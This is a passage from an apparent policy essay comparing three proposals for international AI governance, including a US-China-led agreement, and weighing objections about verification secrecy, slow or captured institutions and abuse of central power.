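The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The council could later admit states with great power or special leverage over AI development, and the coalition would expand to as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues propose introducing this in stages. They expect other states to join as the danger becomes clearer to them, and would offer those states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant states could face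 sanctions. As a last resort, members could disrupt a forbidden project.

The three designs cover the tasks in different ways.

| | Jurisdictional certification | Four institutions | US-China-led agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Minimum standards for national oversight | National limits based on computing power, harmonised by an agency | Strict limits that the parties can change |
| Verification | Of national regulators | Of national regulation, later of data centres | Of chips, their use and research |
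| States with new developers | Lose customers and chips if uncertified | Lose chips if uncertified | Face sanctions or disruption if they refuse |
| The two host states | Feel pressure only if others will give up their products | China could gain chips, the US has little to fear | Restrain each other by consent |
| Third states | Can be members | Can join the agency, but only allies join the project | Can join, with a council seat for some |
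| Main reason to join | Trade | Chips | Fear of superintelligence |

None of the designs focuses on incident reports, where a small improvement would have helped Australia most. The designs also divide power differently. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but most third states would then live under rules that two other states had written.

### Objections to a higher level

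Neither host state is likely to accept a supranational authority that can overrule it. Political will is also a problem for weaker arrangements, since Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have enough of it even for an agreement led by the two hosts. The EU renewed its push for a global pact in November, through the G7, the G20 and the UN, in the hope that the midterm elections had weakened President Trump. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said this would take time.

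The EU, Japan and South Korea, for example, could start a certification scheme without the hosts. But if the United States then failed the examination, they would have to keep American models out of their economies. Losing two models for less than three weeks alarmed many Europeans, so few governments would choose to lose nearly all the best ones.

A second difficulty is that inspectors may learn secrets, which is also a risk with bilateral inspection. An agency that holds copies of models for testing also becomes a target for thieves. Certification avoids part of this problem because the international examiners mostly look at regulators. Engineers may solve more of it. Belfield describes a proposal to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is secretly busy with a training run cannot answer in time, and the auditor learns only whether the chip was busy. But Scher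 and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, and they accept that secrets may leak. Until better equipment exists, a government that wants strict verification has to accept this risk.

International bodies are also often slow, and the companies or states they supervise may capture them. The EU's experience partly supports the concern about slowness, since its AI Office was still asking basic questions about incidents three months after gaining its powers. But national governments can be slow too. Australia's prime minister's office heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email reached another part of the same government. The concern about capture is harder to answer, because any body that tests frontier models needs experts, many of whom have worked for the developers or hope to. A council of just the United States and China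 would be quick, but the two states it was supposed to restrain would also run it.

The last objection is that somebody could abuse central power. It has little force against inspectors who can only report what they find, but much more against a body that can ban research or order sabotage. A government with influence over such a body could get it to declare its rivals' harmless projects dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier.

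National governments can abuse their power over AI as well. The American order in June came in a private letter without specific reasons, and Anthropic, which supports a power to block unsafe models, objected that the process was neither transparent nor fair. An international body would have to explain itself to more than one government. But developers and users can often escape one government's misuse of power by turning to another country, and there is no good answer yet to the objection that a world authority would leave them nowhere else to go.
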